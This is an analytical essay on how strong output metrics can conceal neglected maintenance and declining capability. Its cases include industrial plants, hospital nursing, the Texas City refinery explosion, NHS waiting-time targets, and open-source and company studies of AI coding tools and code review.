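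In one pair of simulations, the same firm recovers fully from a temporary revenue shock of 25% but never recovers from one of 30%. Revenue follows a similar path in both cases at first, so an investor watching it during the downturn would have trouble telling whether the firm would recover.

Rahmandad and colleagues then let demand vary at random and ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of demand volatility and managerial response. Where demand was volatile and managers focused heavily on revenue, most firms failed. The revenue-focused firms that survived had smoother revenue than cautious firms. The most aggressive survivors were disproportionately firms that had long runs of good demand, and they earned above-average returns. Anyone who studied only the surviving firms could conclude that cutting investment in bad times was good management. The same bias may explain some of the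 favourable results in the accounting studies, if failed firms had dropped out of their data.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the threshold for any real company. It also assumes that managers never change their rule. Rahmandad and colleagues accept that many managers would eventually notice the damage, but expect them to notice it late. A manager who gets through one downturn by cutting training will probably cut more in the next, because it worked. Each success takes the firm closer to a threshold that nobody can see or locate from past downturns.

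### Why managers overrate pressure

Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from ordinary months. The manager in Repenning and Sterman's example credited pressure with six extra hours per worker, when only two came from extra effort. He will therefore probably apply pressure again.

Later, capability declines and output falls again. The decision that caused the decline is months old and its effects are diffuse, while the manager can see the workers directly. He concludes that they are slacking and pushes them harder. Output rises again, which seems to prove him right. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error.

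Workers often make the error harder to detect. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club". Each engineer overstated progress and hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come to light first and give them time to catch up. A manager who discovers this has real evidence that his staff conceal problems. He then asks for more status reports, which take up more of their time.

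The general manager of the carmaker's electronics division wanted a new product development process and 50% more throughput within two years. The programme missed most of its goals. Managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers said they'd never had time to take the courses or learn the tools on top of their normal work. The same manager had earlier led a factory programme that cut average production time from about 15 days to less than one, so his leadership style alone can't explain the failure. The contrast fits the model, because improvements in product development take longer to pay off.

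Repenning and Sterman based their account on 64 interviews with 56 people after both programmes had ended, and they checked the interviews against company records. They deliberately chose a dramatic success and a failure. Their study is good evidence that managers can make the error, but it can't show how often they do.

Firms also reward behaviour that keeps them in the trap. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he owed his career to rescuing troubled programmes. People who prevent the trouble have no rescue to point to, so over time firms promote more people who are good at handling emergencies.

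### Escaping the trap at Du Pont and Lima

Du Pont's mechanics were spending their days on urgent repairs, and in 1991 the company began trying to escape this trap. A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing exercise called the Manufacturing Game. Players run a plant with frequent breakdowns. If they skimp on planned maintenance, costs stay down for a while, but then uptime falls and costs climb. Players who invest in maintenance see costs rise and uptime fall before both improve. Staff could therefore experience this difficult early period in an afternoon and know to expect it in the plant. About 1,200 people had taken the workshop by the end of 1992.

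| | Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 | 23 comparison plants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in time between pump failures, each time operating experience doubled | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | −20% | +7% |

The comparison plants make this stronger evidence than a before-and-after figure. But nobody assigned plants to the programme at random. The programme needed willing staff, and plants with energetic managers may have joined sooner and might have improved anyway. Repenning and Sterman call the 23 plants comparable but don't say in what respects.

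The gains were also hard to protect. One team member predicted that managers would take people off the programme as soon as the problems subsided. Company-wide cost cuts did bring large job losses, which limited the programme's expansion.

Ledet took early retirement and then worked with other companies that wanted the game, including British Petroleum. At its Lima refinery, maintenance costs rose before the pumps became more reliable, and annual pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The programme began three years after the 1991 figure, so some of the fall may have come earlier.

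A smaller case at Lima illustrates the trap better than the totals do. The refinery was burning off butane as waste until one team stopped it in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known the problem and the solution for eight years, and most of the equipment was already on site, but they had believed there was no time or money for improvements.

The people who reported these results had a stake in them. Ledet had helped create the programme and was working with companies that used it, and Sterman had co-written a 1997 paper on the maintenance game. The summary of Lima's finances also gives the ratio of new value to cost as 143 to 1, although its figures of $43 million a year and $320,000 yield about 134 to 1. The direction of the results is believable, since costs rose before they fell, as the model predicted, but their size needs confirmation from someone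 with less at stake.

Evidence from outside industry is thinner. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper on "human systems", notes that empirical work on the trap has centred on manufacturing and petrochemicals. The paper extends the idea to bridges, foster care, prisons and health care, but as a hypothesis for others to test.

### The productivity J-curve

A shop that raises maintenance looks worse before it looks better, and the same can happen to a whole economy. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) studies general purpose technologies such as computers and AI. To benefit from one, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its processes and work out what to sell. National statistics count little of this effort as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making the effort and too high when the benefits arrive, and the error traces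 a J over time.

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a year. The firm sends ten of them on a year's training course, and the other 90 make 900 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm has also produced skills worth, say, 100 units. The next year all 100 workers make 1,080 units, and measured productivity rises by 20%. If statisticians had counted the training as output, growth would have been zero in the first year and 8% in the second. That 8% would be a return on skills the firm had already paid for, rather than an efficiency gain that required no investment.

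In the J-curve, a rise in unmeasured investment makes an improving system look unproductive. The capability trap is the reverse, since a cut in unmeasured maintenance makes a declining system look productive.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the missing investment from share prices. If a dollar of computer equipment adds more than a dollar to a firm's market value, they attribute the excess to training and other assets that came with the equipment, along with the cost of installing it. After adjusting for computer hardware and software, they conclude that the level of US total factor productivity (output relative to measured labour and capital) was 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. In a 2018 summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and called the effects of AI "small but growing". These estimates depend on investors valuing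 firms correctly. A high share price can also reflect a near-monopoly or too much optimism, so the method could overstate hidden capability.

The pattern also varies by country. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied a similar method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. Correcting for software alone raised US productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points, but the corrections were much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. When a country's estimate implied that investors valued an asset below its cost, the researchers treated it as an anomaly and used the five-country average instead. This makes hidden investment easier to find because it excludes cases in which firms wasted their money.

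A dip in productivity can also be a real loss. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses using census surveys from 2017 and 2021. At first, productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase on their index of AI use. A second method, meant to isolate causation, gave a loss of roughly 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and they don't treat that figure as typical. Early adopters later had stronger growth, but this finding covers only those that survived, which recalls the lucky survivors in *Making the Numbers?*.

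They attribute the early losses mainly to disrupted production and only partly to uncounted investment. At older plants, roughly half of the loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had made the plants more productive. These plants let an existing capability lapse while they tried to build a new one. Their preliminary results suggest that a manager can't assume a dip after adopting AI reflects an investment that will pay off.

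A rise in measured productivity is ambiguous too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Brynjolfsson estimated US productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He said the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The Decoder pointed out that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm. Even if he is right about the phase, his model implies that measured growth overstates the true rate, because part of it is a return on investment that the statistics never counted.

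## How do hospitals and industrial plants keep good numbers while problems build up?

The machine-shop manager who insisted on 80 units every period kept output on target by cutting servicing hours. Staff can also keep output on target by doing hidden repairs, as the two machinists did on their Saturdays. This work leaves no record, so to measure it, researchers usually have to follow people around.

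### What nurses repair during a shift

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and on interviews with twelve nurses. Tucker and Edmondson chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for good nursing. They recorded 194 failures, or six to seven per eight-hour shift. In 28, someone had done a task wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were obstacles, such as missing medication, broken equipment or the wrong food on a diabetic patient's tray.

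Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses responded to 93% of obstacles by doing only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. The other 7% of responses drew someone's attention to the cause, and even a brief mention to the department responsible counted. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen and whoever ran the supply didn't hear about the shortage.

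Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per shift coping with failures. The nurses made up much of this time by cutting lunches short, postponing breaks and staying late without pay. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed late, by 45 minutes on average. A hospital that divided patients treated by paid hours would therefore have seen little sign of the failures. A count of patients treated would also have missed the extra night one patient spent in intensive care because a medicine arrived late, since each patient counts once regardless of length of stay.

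Tucker and Edmondson call this an illusory equilibrium. Each quick fix removes the obstacle and gives the nurse some satisfaction, but it also takes time she could have spent finding the cause. The same failures return, and after a delay some nurses burn out and leave. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the nurses had nothing left over once they had cared for their patients, and that hospitals had no way to learn from individual failures. The most experienced nurses were especially good at quick fixes. Faults could therefore be unusually hard to see on a ward with excellent staff, and the ward could have more to lose when a veteran resigns.

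The managers had little chance of noticing the problems. Most of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with disruptions alone, and some feared that asking for help would make them look incompetent. Tucker and Edmondson conclude that managers who hear nothing about failures most likely aren't present or receptive enough. They recommend valuing the "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the manager and the supply department.

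The study is good evidence that nurses at respected hospitals often work around failures and rarely report them. It is weaker evidence of what happens next, because the researchers didn't follow the wards long enough to see whether they deteriorated, and a third of the observation hours came from one intensive care unit. The claim about burnout rests on interviews and the logic of the model.

### Decompensation

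Doctors say a heart is decompensating when it can no longer make up for its disease. Researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how systems cope with surprises, also use the word for organisations and machines. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines decompensation as a system exhausting its capacity to respond while disturbances cascade. In the first phase, people or automatic controls offset a growing disturbance, and performance looks stable. In the second, they can't offset any more of it, and performance drops.

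A hypothetical ward shows why the drop can be sudden. A nurse's patients need 420 minutes of care in a 480-minute shift. That leaves 60 minutes, and she is willing to stay 45 minutes late, so she has 105 minutes to fix failures. Each failure takes five minutes to fix. There are six failures per shift at first, and that number rises by three every month. Once the fixes take more than 105 minutes, she has to skip some care, such as finishing a handover. Every five minutes of skipped care causes two extra failures per shift the next month.

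| Month | Failures per shift | Minutes needed for fixes | Spare minutes left | Share of care delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 | 75 | 100% |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 30 | 100% |
| 5 | 21 | 105 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 24 | 120 | 0 | 96% |
| 7 | 33 | 165 | 0 | 86% |
| 8 | 60 | 300 | 0 | 54% |

The ward delivers all its care for months while the nurse's spare time disappears, and three months after the last perfect month it delivers about half. Paid hours never change. Timing the fixes would have shown them rising from 30 minutes to 105 by month 5, with no gain in care. This rising effort for the same output is a warning sign. Unpaid overtime roughly indicates it from month 3, but not conclusively, since sicker patients would also make the nurse work longer. Slower responses are another sign, because Woods describes the danger as an organisation adapting too slowly to keep pace with events.

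Spare capacity is easy to cut because it looks like waste when nothing is going wrong. Woods (2019) points out that the capacity to adapt has to exist before anyone needs it, and warns that organisations under production pressure can remove it without realising what it was for. If the ward's managers gave the nurse enough extra patients to fill her 60 spare minutes in month 0, output per paid hour would rise by 14%. But she could then absorb only 45 minutes of fixes, and the ward would start to miss care in month 2 instead of month 6.

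In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe two other ways systems fail. People can work at cross-purposes, helping one part of the system but harming the whole, as the nurse did when she solved her linen shortage by creating one elsewhere. They can also rely too heavily on methods that worked in the past. Both patterns can occur while output is good, and the second is prominent in one of the most thoroughly investigated industrial accidents in the United States.

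### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes petrol components. They overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded. Fifteen people died, all in or near office trailers parked close to the unit, and another 180 were injured. Some contract workers had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating the site's injury record, according to *Chemical Safety Board findings vs. OSHA's emphasis on the numbers*, an article in the safety trade publication ISHN.

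The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, set out the causes of one explosion in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Sixteen minutes before the explosion, a tower at the refinery held 158 feet of liquid while the control system indicated 7.9 feet. Managers had known before the restart that the level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. Operators didn't report these events, and managers didn't look for them in the computer records. Each startup that ended without an accident could make overfilling the tower seem safer than it was.

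BP's main safety figure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. It excludes deaths. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. Three workers died in accidents at the refinery that year, and a ruptured furnace pipe started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. The refinery also made more than $1 billion in profit, its highest ever and the most of any BP refinery.

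BP had other figures that gave a very different picture:

| Measure at Texas City | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital spending | Down 84% from 1992 to 2000 |
| Total maintenance spending | Down 41% during the 1990s |
| Escapes of material from pipes and vessels | Up from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004 |
| Process safety action items closed | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |
| Mechanical availability, 2004 | 79th of 82 US refineries |

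Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, while personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls. The two depend on different work. In 2004 staff made 48,000 observations of how people at the site behaved, under a programme that rarely examined equipment or safety systems. Such a programme could well prevent falls and cuts, and so improve the injury rate, without anyone checking whether a pipe had worn thin. The injury rate may have been accurate, but it measured personal safety when process safety mattered most.

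Pay reinforced the gap. Half of the site's bonus depended on cost and a tenth on safety, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in it was the injury rate. The manager in charge of process safety said that the closure rate for action items had dropped after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003, which suggests that the formula mattered. One before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a growing backlog, but the drop fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

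Maintenance spending at Texas City was also misleading. It rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Benchmarks then showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its managers adopted a goal of cutting it by 25%. Du Pont had been in a similar position in 1991.

The refinery also relied on people to make up for poor equipment. A July 2004 strategy document proposed relying on staff and procedures instead of new hardware where possible. It said staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". In Woods's terms, BP was using up spare capacity to save capital, even though staffing cuts had already led to high overtime.

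BP's managers had several warnings before the explosion. A 2002 study raised serious concerns about a major accident, and a follow-up linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Consultants who surveyed more than 1,000 employees in late 2004 found an exceptional fear of catastrophe. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion said the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. BP's vice-president for refining safety told investigators that executives had considered intervening further but didn't because injury rates were improving. This account is the clearest evidence that the injury rate not only failed to reflect the danger but also affected a decision.

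### What the investigators concluded

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the low injury rate was a misleading indicator of process safety, and that cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. On the Board's recommendation, BP set up an outside panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had treated falling injury rates as evidence of acceptable process safety, which created a "false sense of confidence". It found weaknesses in process safety at all five sites.

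The two bodies differed on the role of cost. The panel lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety to save money, though it thought BP hadn't always provided enough. It also had a different task, because BP had asked it to assess the company's safety management and culture rather than find the cause of the explosion. The two bodies' agreement about the injury rate holds whatever BP's motives were.

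Investigators who begin with a disaster tend to find warnings because they know which ones to look for. Other refineries may have had similar budgets and injury rates and never exploded, so the Texas City case can't show how often a good injury rate conceals serious danger. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that before the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, the company's policies again focused on production and personal safety, and individual performance plans contained no process safety metrics. The two cases at one company are suggestive, but both were investigated because they ended in disaster, so they can't establish a rate.

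A simpler reason to distrust a clean record is that major accidents can be rare even at neglected plants. Suppose that poor upkeep raises a plant's annual chance of a major accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, a twentyfold increase. The well-kept plant has a 99.5% chance of getting through five years without one, and the neglected plant still has a 90% chance, so five good years would barely help anyone tell them apart. The panel also warned that time without an accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well.

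### Waiting-time targets in England

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that a strong output target doesn't always damage unmeasured work. In the early 2000s the British government imposed maximum waiting times on hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) and put heavy pressure on managers to meet them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that hospitals would take effort away from less closely watched care, at least if that care and the targeted care drew on the same staff time.

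Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, looked for this harm by comparing England with Scotland, which didn't adopt the English regime. Comparing the changes in waiting times should remove the effect of anything that shortened waits in both countries, such as better surgical techniques. They then compared hospitals within England to see whether those under more pressure from the targets responded more, and to allow for any extra resources that came with the targets. They found that waiting times fell as intended, with no diversion of activity from less monitored care, and that patients' health on leaving hospital didn't get worse.

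The result is stronger evidence about targets than a single disaster, because it has a comparison group and covers hospitals that weren't selected for having failed. But other differences between England and Scotland may have changed at the same time. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England with Wales instead. It reports that the two had similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in how they treated hospitals that missed their targets. Comparing them therefore helps separate the effect of setting a target from the effect of enforcing it.

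A more basic limit is that researchers can test for harm to less monitored care only if that care leaves some record. Patients' health when they leave hospital also doesn't reveal harm that appears a year later, or harm to people who were never admitted. The finding therefore counts against the idea that hospitals met the targets by letting other care broadly deteriorate, but it is weaker evidence against slow or unrecorded harm.

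From 2004, another English target required emergency departments to treat and then admit or discharge patients within four hours. *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes an economics paper that used the bunching of waiting times just before the limit to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. Affected patients waited 19 minutes less, and deaths fell by 14%. The target also distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them for expensive inpatient care. The paper compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had probably saved lives.

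In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), the political scientists Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood accepted that reported waits had fallen sharply, but they also collected cases of gaming, which is behaviour that meets a target while defeating its purpose. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. There was evidence that staff in about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" recorded response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.

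Their most serious case was the Bristol Eye Hospital. It met its target for new patients' first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms linked the delays to loss of sight in 25 patients over two years, probably an undercount. A follow-up appointment is similar to maintenance because the doctor checks on a known condition before it does irreversible damage.

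Bevan and Hood's cases show that gaming occurred and that it did great harm in Bristol, but not how common it was across the NHS. Propper and colleagues tested for a general shift away from less monitored care, which a few bad hospitals might not cause. Both could be right, because a national average can hold steady while patients at one clinic go blind. A measure of patients' health when they leave a hospital ward would also miss those clinic patients.

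### What separates the cases

These cases can't establish a general rule, because there are too few of them and researchers chose them for reasons that differ too much. They do suggest some conditions that affect how much good numbers can overstate a system's health.

When neglect takes years to cause harm, the managers responsible may have left by then. An emergency patient who waits too long may die soon afterwards, so the harm from bad decisions appears while the people who made them are still in charge. The Bristol patients lost their sight more slowly, but fast enough for staff to connect some of the losses to the missed appointments. At Texas City, the cuts began in the 1990s and the explosion came in 2005. The consultants who surveyed the refinery noted that managers could avoid the cost of keeping equipment sound because the consequences might arrive "on someone else's watch".

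Spare capacity is harder to interpret because it can protect a system or hide its decline. A hospital with unused operating time could shorten waits without taking surgeons away from other patients. For the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study, the spare capacity was their own breaks and evenings, which they used to deal with the same failures week after week. Spare capacity helps most when managers know how much is left and use the extra time to remove the cause of the failures. When only the people supplying it know about it, managers can learn very little about the system's health from steady output.

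Measured work is more likely to displace other work when both need the same people, money or equipment. In Bristol, first appointments and follow-ups competed for the same clinic time, so each extra new patient could displace a follow-up. At Texas City, inspections and repairs often required a unit to be shut down, and employees told the consultants that dangerous conditions persisted because "the unit cannot come down now". The waiting-time targets were less likely to cause this conflict where hospitals had extra resources or could organise the same work better.

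The four-hour target had a further advantage, since shorter waits were part of good emergency care. A hospital that met the target honestly helped patients somewhat, even if the target distorted other decisions. Lowering the injury rate at Texas City was also worthwhile, but it did not repair the level transmitter.

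## What happened to maintenance when software teams adopted AI coding tools?

Tucker and Edmondson had to follow nurses around to see the repairs they made. Software researchers can instead use sites such as GitHub, which keep a dated record of every proposed change, review comment and revision. These records cover some of the maintenance that a count of merged pull requests leaves out, and researchers have used them to check whether review and rework changed when AI coding tools began to spread in 2021.

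### Copilot's preview, 2021–22

In June 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. It supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, treated this difference as a natural experiment. They followed 2,755 Microsoft-owned open-source projects for the year before and the year after the release, and compared changes in the 1,660 written mainly in supported languages with changes in the other 1,095.

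The supported projects added 17.7% more lines of code a month than the comparison projects and received 4.3% more pull requests. Xu and colleagues also found more rework. For the same number of pull requests, people added 2.4% more commits (saved sets of changes) after the initial submission. This increase was statistically unclear for the first few months and clearer from about the sixth, which is consistent with people adopting the tool gradually.

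They then looked at 1,699 individual contributors and sorted them by how many commits each had made before the preview. They call the most active quarter "core developers."

| Commits before the preview | Change in commits | Change in pull requests | Change in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
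| Highest quarter (core developers) | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people submit more code, and that experts then had to review it instead of writing their own. If so, a project's output metric would rise while its experts did more maintenance, which the metric doesn't count.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers did not observe who used Copilot. GitHub restricted the preview to selected users, so they chose Microsoft's projects, whose contributors were more likely to have access. The 6.5% rise in reviews is significant only at the 10% level. Core developers also reviewed pull requests in about 5% more projects, and the evidence for that increase is stronger.

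The increase in reviews and the fall in commits don't match well in size either. By the paper's estimate, each core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would have to be very long to take up the time of 164 commits. The fall in commits may not mean core developers did less work, because their own pull requests didn't clearly change and a programmer can package the same work into fewer commits. The main text also overstates one result by converting a coefficient of −0.357 into a 42.9% decrease in core developers' commits relative to other contributors, when the correct figure is about 30%.

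Regression to the mean could produce much of the pattern in the table. People chosen for a very busy or very quiet year tend to move back toward their usual level of activity the next year, with or without a new tool. This would create the order seen in the table, where the change in commits runs from +43.5% in the quietest group to −19% in the busiest. The researchers could largely remove this effect by comparing core developers in supported languages only with core developers in the other languages, but it isn't clear from the paper's equations whether they did.

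Xu and colleagues assume that rework measures technical debt, which is also debatable. A team that fixes a fault before the merge doesn't defer that work, so more rework could mean that review was effective. The supported projects' lines of code also rose much faster than their pull requests, so the typical pull request probably got bigger. The researchers controlled for the number of pull requests but not for their size, and a bigger change would probably need more corrections even if each line were just as good.

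Copilot's preview was an early autocomplete tool, and the projects' records end in July 2022. The results suggest that even a tool that only finishes a programmer's lines can put pressure on code review, but they provide little evidence of how much pressure newer tools create.

### Cursor in open-source projects

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a whole project, edit many files and run tests after a programmer describes what she wants. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimated its effect on 806 open-source projects, most of which adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study matched these with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting it.

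In the first month, adopters added an estimated three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 28.6%, with no clear change in commits.

The code got worse and stayed worse. He and colleagues scanned each project with SonarQube, a program that flags likely faults and poor structure. The number of warnings rose by 30.3%, and the score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 41.6%. (The paper's discussion twice gives the second figure as about 25%, which doesn't match its results table.) The share of duplicated code didn't clearly change.

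The gain looks brief and the damage lasting partly because lines added are counted afresh each month, while warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines with one warning in every 20, and normally adds 1,000 lines a month. After six months it has 16,000 lines and 800 warnings. If it instead adds 4,000 lines in the first month and then returns to normal, it ends with 19,000 lines and 950 warnings, about 19% more warnings even though the rate per line hasn't changed.

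After accounting for each project's size and recent activity, He et al. found that Cursor had no detectable effect on the number of warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher, so besides there being more code, it was probably somewhat harder to follow.

They also tested whether the accumulated problems slowed projects down later. Each month, they predicted how many lines a project would add the next month from its current complexity, recent output, size and whether it had adopted Cursor. Because fast work can also create complexity, they used complexity from earlier months as a stand-in for the current figure, assuming later events couldn't have influenced it. They ran a separate model with warnings in place of complexity.

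The coefficient was −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings. The figures are in logarithms, so a doubling of complexity has this effect on the lines added in the next month:

**2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61, or 39% fewer lines**

Doubling the warnings gives about 33% fewer. The paper's text reports falls of 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't follow from its own coefficients.

The measured rise in complexity was only 41.6%, though, and for that rise the same calculation gives 22% fewer lines. The model's estimate for Cursor itself is a gain of 184%, so the extra complexity would cancel only a small part of it. He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the whole gain, and they accept that this is unlikely. Their account resembles the capability trap, since fast work creates problems that slow later work, but the problems seem too small to have ended the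 gain within two months.

They suggest that many developers also tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output was still higher in months when somebody edited the project's Cursor settings, which supports this explanation. But a month with an edit has at least one commit by definition, so these months would look busier than average anyway.

These estimates depend on knowing when a project adopted Cursor. The researchers used the date a Cursor configuration file was first saved in the project. But people can use Cursor without such a file, and the file can remain for years after everyone stops using Cursor. Some of the comparison projects may therefore have used Cursor, and many probably used other AI tools. These errors would usually make the measured effects too small. Consistent with this, warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who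 edited the configuration file also made at least 80% of the commits.

Another error could inflate the estimated gain in the first month. A developer who starts a major rewrite may set up a new tool in the same week, and the rewrite would then look like an effect of the tool. Adopters and comparison projects followed similar trends before adoption, but this can't rule out the error because the rewrite would begin in the adoption month itself. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person's plans could easily change a project's monthly total.

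### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Open-source volunteers, by contrast, have no quota and can drop a tool whenever they like.

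The company reached its target in the tenth month.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows a rise to 2.09 times the early 2025 baseline. Little changed when the target was announced. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when she began using AI and kept rising as she used it more. By April 2026, this rise brought her to 1.46 times her earlier rate in the most cautious of the main estimates, which excludes changes that affected the whole company. Other methods gave smaller and less certain figures for the average effect of adoption, because the researchers could only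 partly separate AI use from everything else that changed in early 2026.

He and colleagues found that pull requests got larger, which suggests developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller ones. Developers worked somewhat more. The share of their recorded activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the average developer was active one more day a month. The extra days explain at most about a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The count of merged pull requests does not include the extra hours or the spending.

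The data didn't include the company's release records, so they can't show whether customers got twice as many improvements. Evidence about releases is older and points to a smaller effect. The Cursor paper by He and colleagues cites a comparison in which new releases of Python packages rose by 17.8% after Copilot became available, relative to R packages, which Copilot's preview didn't support.

The company's maintenance pull requests, which include dependency updates, new tests, better documentation and cleanup, grew about as fast as pull requests in general, to 1.9 times their earlier level at April 2026 usage. Review, another part of maintenance, didn't count towards the target and fell behind. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this split, but a single company can't confirm the model. Human review would also probably have fallen behind even without a target, since AI had made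 writing code much faster than reading it.

Human reviewers did more work in total. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while its pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its size. Combining the growth with the percentages in the table gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
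| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no written comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. A manager who only counted reviews would have seen a large increase and missed the decline in the share of changes reviewed.

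Waiting times were misleading too. He and colleagues tracked the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge, which the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. For all merged pull requests, it rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received written human comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more pull requests were merged without written human comments, although it could easily have suggested that reviewers had caught up.

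### Do flat revert rates show that the code is healthy?

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. If thinner human review had let many more faults through, the share of pull requests that were reverts should have risen. It stayed roughly flat across the company, falling slightly. The merge rate, which He and colleagues also describe as essentially flat, slipped from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't claim to have ruled out slower damage.

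The merge rate is weak evidence either way, because pull requests no longer have to meet the same standard when a company loosens review or hands it to software. Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. If a change breaks a login page, customers will complain whether or not anybody reviewed it, and a developer will probably undo it within hours. A flat revert rate therefore suggests that obvious faults that appear quickly have not become more common.

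A flat revert rate gives much less assurance about other faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. The rate can stay flat even if the share of faulty changes doubles. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty, developers notice half of the faults within a month, and they revert half of those they notice. The revert rate is 1%. If AI raises the share of faulty changes to 8%, but developers notice only a quarter of the faults because fewer people read the code, the revert rate is still 1%. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the company's data shows that this happened.

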